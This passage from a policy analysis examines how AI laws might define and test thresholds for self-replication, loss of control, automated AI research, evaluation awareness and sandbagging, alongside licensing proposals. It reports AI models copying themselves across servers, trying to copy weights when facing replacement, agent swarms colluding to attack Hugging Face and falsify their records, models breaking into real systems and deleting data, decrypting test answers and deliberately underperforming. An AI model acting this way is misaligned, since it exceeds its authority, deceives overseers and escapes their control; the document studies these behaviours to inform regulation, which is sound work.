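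Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations when it needed just one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model with a 6.7 percent chance of success per try would score 50 percent on that measure (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). The measure is fair if a model can fail unnoticed and try again, but generous if the first failure alerts a security team.

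### Tests of the whole sequence

RepliBench scores each step separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) combined several steps in one task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a server, install a language model there and check that it responded. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

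| Model | Released | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

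In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, and successive copies reached Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers ended it.

The servers were easy targets because each had one deliberate weakness and no defences behind it. The researchers cautioned that real networks often have monitoring and stronger protection, according to Euronews (2026). The experiment also didn't test whether a copy could survive once somebody tried to remove it. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another replication test, criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and the cost of computing.

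Persistence largely decides whether copies multiply or die out. On average, each copy must produce more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × success rate per attempt

At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy needs at least four attempts for the number of copies to grow (4 × 0.33 = 1.32). At 6 percent, it needs 17. A law could therefore define dangerous replication by the expected number of new copies under realistic defences. This would be more informative than a success rate against an undefended server, but someone would have to estimate how quickly defenders react.

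The latest tests use much cheaper equipment. Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied household devices such as television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version of the whole process. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study, GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five runs, and to seven in the fifth. Passing notes about past errors from one generation to the next raised installation success from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

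Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A small model that replicated itself would be slow, but there would be no central point at which to switch it off. In one demonstration, the researchers themselves spread a model across 15 television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

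Critics replied that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They are right about self-replication under the strict definition, because GLM-5.2 spread a different model. The same objection applies to the Claude and GPT results in the table above, but not to Qwen's. Still, a network of unwanted AI agents is hard to remove whether or not they are copies of the model that installed them. A law should therefore cover a model that spreads itself or another model without authorisation.

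Companies, by contrast, have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's original policy treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. One argument for these changes is that replication does little damage unless a model can also do something harmful with its copies. But the companies dropped the threshold while replication success rates were climbing steeply, and Stelling and colleagues found the companies' planned protections against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped".

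There is less evidence about whether models tend to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, such as a threat to the service they were running. They also cite a 2024 study in which models that were told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere. Both studies used artificial settings, and UK AISI found little evidence of replication outside controlled environments.

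### What the laws name

American frontier laws don't mention replication by name. They refer to control, and mostly describe events.

| Source | Wording, in short | What it names | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (rescinded) | Evading human control through deception or obfuscation | Capability | No |
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | Evading the control of the developer or user | Possible event | The risk must be of catastrophic harm |
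| California SB 53, reportable incident | Loss of control | Event | Yes |
| California SB 53, reportable incident | Deceiving the developer to get around controls | Event | No, but catastrophic risk must materially increase |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), reportable incident | Loss of control | Event | No |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Acting autonomously without a user's request | Event | No, but the risk of critical harm must increase |
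| EU Code of Practice | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Risk | No |

The EU Code comes closest to covering all three kinds of evidence. It lists possible sources of the risk, including self-replication, deception and models that improve other models on their own. Before anything has gone wrong, a developer therefore has to consider what its model can do and what it tends to do. California's definition of catastrophic risk also requires some foresight, but it leaves developers to work out which capabilities and tendencies could lead a model to evade control.

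"Control" is ambiguous. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and developers and users can want different things. A model that refuses to help a user build a weapon is disobeying the user, though this would not usually be called a loss of control. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses control of the model, but the thief may control it completely. Because SB 53 lists stolen weights separately, "loss of control" presumably refers to the model's own behaviour, but the law would be clearer if it stated this.

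The original RAISE Act avoided some of this difficulty. According to Alston & Bird, its reportable events included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. Investigators can check both against instructions and logs without deciding who was in control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to transcripts and staff.

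Some agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test scored them. Agents took part even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also worked on falsifying their own records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. In a later episode, which METR did not investigate, agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

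### The Claude incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three break-ins by the company's own models. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during security exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

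Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for an account it needed. Obtaining money is one of the skills RepliBench measures, but the model was looking for it to complete the exercise, not to copy itself. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

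Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercises. The assessment does not cover a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during testing by the AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

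### Which definitions the incidents meet

Neither company's case involved any reported death or injury, and neither came near 50 deaths. The table assumes that each law was in force and that the models used enough training compute for each law to cover them, which is doubtful for Claude.

| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | The four Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, loss of control | No: nobody was hurt | No: nobody was hurt |
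| California, deceiving the developer | Arguably | No: Anthropic found no concealment |
| FRONTIER Act, loss of control | Probably | Arguably |
| Original RAISE Act, unrequested action or control failure | Probably | Probably |
| EU Code, loss of control | Yes, as evidence of the risk | Yes, as evidence of the risk |

Whether the Hugging Face episode was reportable under California's SB 53 depends on the falsified records. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than its safety monitoring, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Both arguments seem weak because 700 agents had just attacked another company, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could make them.

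The Claude cases fit SB 53's cyber clause better than its control clause. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its causes of catastrophe, and the models did roughly that at a far smaller scale. It is less clear whether they also "evaded control", because Anthropic's contractor had left the connection open and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Officials would want to know about such a case either way, which is another reason to base reporting on observable events, such as a model's unauthorised access to an outside system.

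A law could set a threshold for tendency by capping how often a model takes harmful actions in a test. In one of Anthropic's follow-up tests, a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do so in a real one.

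### Automated AI research

A newer threshold concerns models that do the work of AI researchers. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors", as Anthropic's Jack Clark put it in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). People might then have little chance to notice faults passed from one version to the next. Faster research could also push models past the cyber and biological thresholds between official reviews.

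OpenAI's 2025 framework applies its High and Critical levels here too. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher as a threshold.

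METR measures the relevant skills with time horizons. A time horizon is like the AI Security Institute's measure of cyber task length, but it covers mostly software work and uses a success rate of 50 percent instead of 80. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in:

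log₂(167 ÷ 27) × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

A time horizon measures capability, and a law could set a threshold in hours. But a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to find its failures, and some research work, such as deciding which question to pursue, has no checkable answer.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. A legal threshold of 50 percent would therefore already have been crossed if it measured the share of merged code, but would be some way off if it measured the share of research and development led by AI.

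The share of work is also a poor guide to how fast research is going. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − share):

- at 26 percent, about 1.35 times
- at 50 percent, 2 times
- at 90 percent, 10 times
- at 99 percent, 100 times.

Real gains would be smaller, because AI takes time to do the work and experiments need computers. But the pattern still makes a threshold hard to set. Moving from 26 to 50 percent changes the pace modestly, while moving from 90 to 99 percent could greatly increase it, and by then officials might have very little time to respond. A threshold high enough to avoid restricting useful coding assistants might therefore come too late.

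Companies could also stay below a threshold by keeping people nominally in charge. A researcher who approves 500 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The company could still describe all 500 as human-led, so an inspector would have to examine what the researcher had actually reviewed.

A share that changes gradually is better suited to regular reporting than to triggering a stop order. Developers could report it every quarter, using a common method that outsiders check, along with how long each generation of models took to build. Stricter consequences could depend on an event that officials can confirm from records, such as an AI system starting a large training run that no person had approved.

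## Can tests show that a model has crossed a threshold?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. Any law with a capability threshold must allow for this, because officials will often have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold when the test results are inconclusive.

### From legal words to a verdict

A phrase such as "significantly help" doesn't specify what to measure, so testers first choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They score the results against a cut-off, and then someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

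Anthropic followed these steps in September 2026 to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make a known weapon. In one test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order.

| Step | What Anthropic did in the DNA test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a proxy task | Tested designs on a computer, without making any DNA | A good design on paper may not work in a laboratory |
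| Elicit | Used a version of the model without its usual safety training | The model may still refuse, lack a useful tool or hold back |
| Score | Graded designs automatically on five criteria | The grader may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't |
| Set a cut-off | Required success on all five criteria for all ten pathogens to reach even "low concern" | The number may have little connection to real harm |
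| Decide | Treated the model as having reached CB-1, although it met all five criteria for only one pathogen | Another reviewer could weigh the same results differently |

Anthropic doubted that differences in these scores would carry over to a real attempt, and plans to drop the test. Nobody can safely perform the real task to find out how well a proxy predicts it. The closest substitute is a laboratory trial with a harmless organism, and the one with 153 novices suggested that written tests overstate practical help.

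Scores can also change when the model doesn't. After Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both stayed far above the cut-off of 0.221, but a change that size could have altered the result on a planning task where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a cut-off of 0.80. Chance alone can move a score by more than that 0.01 margin. On a test with 100 questions, a model that answers 80 percent correctly in the long run will usually score between 72 and 88.

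Even a score beyond the cut-off may not show that a model has crossed a threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and the people being manipulated were simulated. That may well be right, but a cut-off does little to constrain a developer that can decide after seeing the score that the test was a poor one.

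### Drawing out a model's best performance

An attacker can spend months working out how to get the most from a model, while a tester may have two weeks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days and said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold.

Better tools can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to the model. In the household-device experiments, notes about earlier mistakes nearly doubled the installation success rate in the best case. The wording of instructions also affects performance. When Anthropic tested whether models could complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, it ran an automated search for the most effective instructions and reported each model's best result.

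Giving a model more computing power during use often raises its score, most simply by allowing more attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 tries at each, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card. Like RepliBench's ten-try scores, this result can hide a low success rate on single tries. A model that solved each challenge 10 percent of the time would score about 96 percent with 30 tries. But allowing longer reasoning doesn't always help. On one version of the side-task test, Mythos 5.1 did about equally well with extended reasoning off and at its maximum setting, though it wrote very little reasoning even at the maximum.

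A model's test result can go out of date as people build better tools for the model. A law that requires testing should specify how much effort testers must make and require a new test after the available tools improve greatly, even if the developer has not retrained the model.

### Rare successes

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 0.3 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others.

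- A tester who makes 100 attempts sees no success with probability 0.997^100 ≈ 74 percent.
- Someone who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95 percent.

So most testers would report that the model never succeeded, even though most persistent attackers would get what they wanted. A tester who sees only failures can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. For 100 attempts, that limit is 3 percent, ten times the real rate in this example.

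Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold takes far more testing. Suppose officials want 95 percent confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts at a task has no more than a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The tester would need about 58,000 attempts with no successes, because the ratio of test attempts to attacker attempts is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58. At $50 an attempt, testing one task would cost about $2.9 million.

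Testing each stage separately takes fewer attempts than testing the whole task. If a task has five stages and the model completes each one 31 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.3 percent of the time (0.31^5). A hundred attempts at each stage would give a fair estimate of those rates, and the tester could multiply them. Multiplying works only if success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

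Rare successes matter most when attackers can easily repeat attempts and failure doesn't harm them. A hacker can run an exploit thousands of times on a private copy of the target software and see immediately whether it worked. A novice growing cells may wait days to learn that a batch has failed, and may not know why, so 1,000 attempts would be impractical.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the weakest models and 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest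 model did best.

These figures probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the question raises the possibility of a test. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model because a fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

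It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models.

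Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. Either is possible, since Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well in some cases where it privately treated a situation as fake and took a forbidden action in others.

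Models' ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for tests of how they tend to behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise the test. Training can also make results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points to OpenAI training that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. It proposes that auditors issue a narrower claim instead of a score. For example, an auditor might conclude only that a model behaves safely in situations it can identify as tests.

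Tests of capability are less affected when a model knows it is being tested, since that knowledge doesn't give it a skill it lacks. But the model can still cheat. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The decryption was impressive, but the test is meant to measure skill at web research.

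### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also score below its true ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would lead officials to underestimate the danger. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models underperformed on selected subjects when told to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that a developer trying to remove a dangerous skill may unintentionally teach the model to hide it instead.

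One way to catch sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Fewer than one guesser in a thousand would score 10 or lower, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small language models. When told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, which defeats the method.

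Researchers can also look for signs of deception inside a model, but the detectors work differently from model to model and often miss kinds of deception they were not built for, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Attempts to recover a skill that a model is hiding have been somewhat more successful. Extra training can bring the skill back, and adding random noise to the model's internal values sometimes raises the score of a model that is holding back.

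Anthropic used an AI grader to check 800 transcripts from its biological and cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, and the grader found no real sign of it. If the grader were perfect, this would mean that fewer than about 0.4 percent of such transcripts contain any. But a model that gave a slightly worse answer might leave no sign, and much rarer behaviour can still matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like the four break-ins by Claude models. The search found those four and no others as serious. A random sample of 800 would almost certainly have missed them all.

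### Ruling out and ruling in

Testers can rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a model lacks a basic skill the harmful task requires. A model that can't answer elementary questions about cell culture can't guide a novice through making a virus. To show that a model has the ability, testers have to get it to do the harmful task or something very close to it.

| Kind of test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
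|---|---|---|
| Easy test of a necessary skill | The danger remains possible | The danger is ruled out, if elicitation was good |
| Realistic demonstration of the harmful task | The danger is ruled in, for the conditions tested | The danger remains possible |

Easy tests were enough to rule out dangerous capabilities in the models of 2023. Today's best models pass most of them, so those tests can no longer do this. The Opus 4.6 system card said in February 2026 that existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Realistic demonstrations are still informative, but they are slow and expensive. The volunteers in the novice trial finished in August 2025, and developers had replaced the models they used by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

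For a growing number of models, neither kind of test can show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Developers now often treat such a model as having crossed it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that by that November, keeping Opus 4.5 below the company's next safety level had become a difficult decision. Anthropic expected to treat later models as above that level for autonomy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, says the company's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk.

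A company may treat a threshold as crossed out of convenience as well as caution. Once it has built filters and security for one model, it can apply them to the next at little extra cost. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place.

The practice can mislead readers about the evidence. In the summary of that system card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section, the company admits it is hard to be sure, and concludes from its tests only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A legislator who read only the summary might think that tests had proved the danger.

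When test results are unclear, whether a model can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof. It can go on sale if officials must show that it is dangerous before they can act, but not if the developer must first show that it is safe.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer or government acts and the level at which it expects serious harm. It has to cover measurement errors and any improvement in the model before the next test. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

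Suppose officials think a model becomes too dangerous when it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and they review models every six months. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4 between reviews, so officials would need to act when a model reached about 16.5 hours. If tests might also understate a model's ability by a third, they should act at a measured 11 hours, because the model could really manage 16.5.

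This assumes steady progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. No reasonable margin would cover a large enough jump, so frequent testing during training is also necessary.

A case from November shows what happens without a margin. In its September system cards, Anthropic gave two main reasons for judging its models below the threshold for automated research. The models were far from replacing its researchers, and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR then estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Although 1.9 is below 2, the estimate is too uncertain to show that the true figure is below 2. A company that wanted a margin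 might have acted at an estimate of 1.5.

Safety margins also catch harmless cases. Anthropic set the filters on Opus 5.5 to block more than strictly necessary while it worked on reducing false alarms, so some people with harmless requests went without help. A law that delays releases with the same caution would hold back safe products.

### Whether the legal terms have agreed tests

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that the plan depends on measurements that don't exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or cyber, chemical, biological,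 radiological and nuclear capabilities. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term.

Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress overrode state AI laws immediately and left the measurements for later, the country could go years without either those laws or a working replacement.

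The objection is strongest for self-improvement and loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. It is slightly overstated for cyber and biology, where testers get useful results from simulated networks and laboratory trials. But testers have not agreed on how hard to try, how many attempts to make, or what score counts as crossing the threshold.

Shared standards could supply much of that. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop methods with developers, researchers and other governments, and set common standards for outside assessments. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. Standards would also need frequent revision because models have quickly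 outgrown the existing tests.

Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons, which private evaluators mostly lack. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, and perhaps start sooner than a new industry of private assessors. She estimates that the House discussion draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Computing for tests is relatively cheap. Hiring experts would be harder, because AI companies can pay them far more.

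Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, think laws can be useful even before the science is ready. California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they assess risk, which gives officials evidence for writing better rules later. Singer and colleagues still want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and check companies' claims.

Until better tests exist, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold will depend heavily on expert judgement. METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research by combining test results with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to do so, but said it was uncertain. An honest statement of uncertainty is more useful than a precise score on a poor test. Officials could make such judgements easier to defend in court by having two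 panels work separately and compare their conclusions.

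## What would broad licensing require?

A licensing law would make training, using or releasing a model conditional on expert judgements about its dangers. Proponents often compare such a law to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of system "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step.

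The tests and the veto depend on each other. Regulators usually want more evidence than companies would collect on their own, so companies test more and follow official methods more closely. In drug regulation, those tests cost far more than the official decision. A law that gave officials a veto over AI models but no agreed tests would lack most of what makes the FDA effective.

### From application to revocation

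Broad licensing would require someone to be responsible for each application. The company that sells access to a model may not be the one that trained it, and it may add or remove safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test a model properly. Drug law makes one firm, the sponsor, responsible for the whole application, even if another firm discovered the drug, and an AI law could do the same.

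The law must also say which stage needs permission. Before training, there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the plan: how much compute and what data the developer will use, how it will protect the weights, and what would make it stop training. Before release, they could test the finished model. Between training and release, the developer might use the model internally for months, including to build its successor.

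OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in. Requiring a licence for internal use might not have either, because testing normally comes before use. Drug law also regulates experiments. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first file a plan with the FDA, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. AI licensing would need a similar rule for dangerous tests, such as requiring proof that the test machines have no route to the internet.

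A license application would probably resemble the system cards that developers already publish, but with much more raw evidence. Officials would need full test records, a version of the model without safeguards, and a description of who would get access. They would also need to know how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

A deadline is useful only if the law also says what happens when officials miss it. Khan explains that CAISI, the federal testing body, could not block a release under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Developers could therefore release models that an understaffed agency had not finished evaluating, whereas a law requiring approval would make them wait.

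The number of staff depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and a team of 12 evaluators spends ten weeks on each. With 48 working weeks in a year, the agency needs:

(30 × 10 ÷ 48) × 12 = 75 evaluators

If each model also has four updates that need a full review, there are 150 applications and the agency needs 375 evaluators.

A licence can come with conditions. Officials might limit a model's advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders, or require the developer to report incidents and apply again after a major change. Someone then has to check that the developer meets those conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26.

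Broad licensing would also require grounds for suspending or revoking a licence, and a way for developers to appeal. A developer can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, revoking the licence doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Officials would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release, because they could not correct a mistake.

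### The federal proposals

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to this description. In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime in which an advanced model needs approval before release. They say it would in effect formalise the control that the Trump administration already exercises. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verifiers would test the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued in September for putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

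It is unclear whether there are enough qualified verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for verification exists yet, so the government should do the work first and gradually hand it over to assessors it has approved. If Congress required approval before that market was established, developers might wait months for a verifier, or verifiers might hire unqualified people.

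The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would use government testers instead. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet official safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

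The SAFE AI Act would create very nearly a licence, except that a model could go ahead unless officials stopped it, whereas the MONITOR Act would require their approval first. The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. It would cover internal use, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

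The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. At METR's estimated pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Officials need time to write standards and hire evaluators, but some of the standards could be out of date before they took effect.

Representative Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act since the July version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block dangerous models. Representative Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that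 has not passed by then.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Sanders and Representatives Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes furthest because it would add a permanent ban on superintelligence to the pause on "advanced" AI development. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The department would define "advanced" by a threshold that changes over time, so developers and legislators cannot know today which models will need review in 2030.

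The ban has a bigger definition problem. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, a system is superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A second test covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In the first test, it is unclear whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and how many tasks make a broad range. On a strict reading, it could cover models already on sale, which match skilled professionals at much of their work. The second test is closer to what most people fear, but nobody has a way to measure whether a system meets it.

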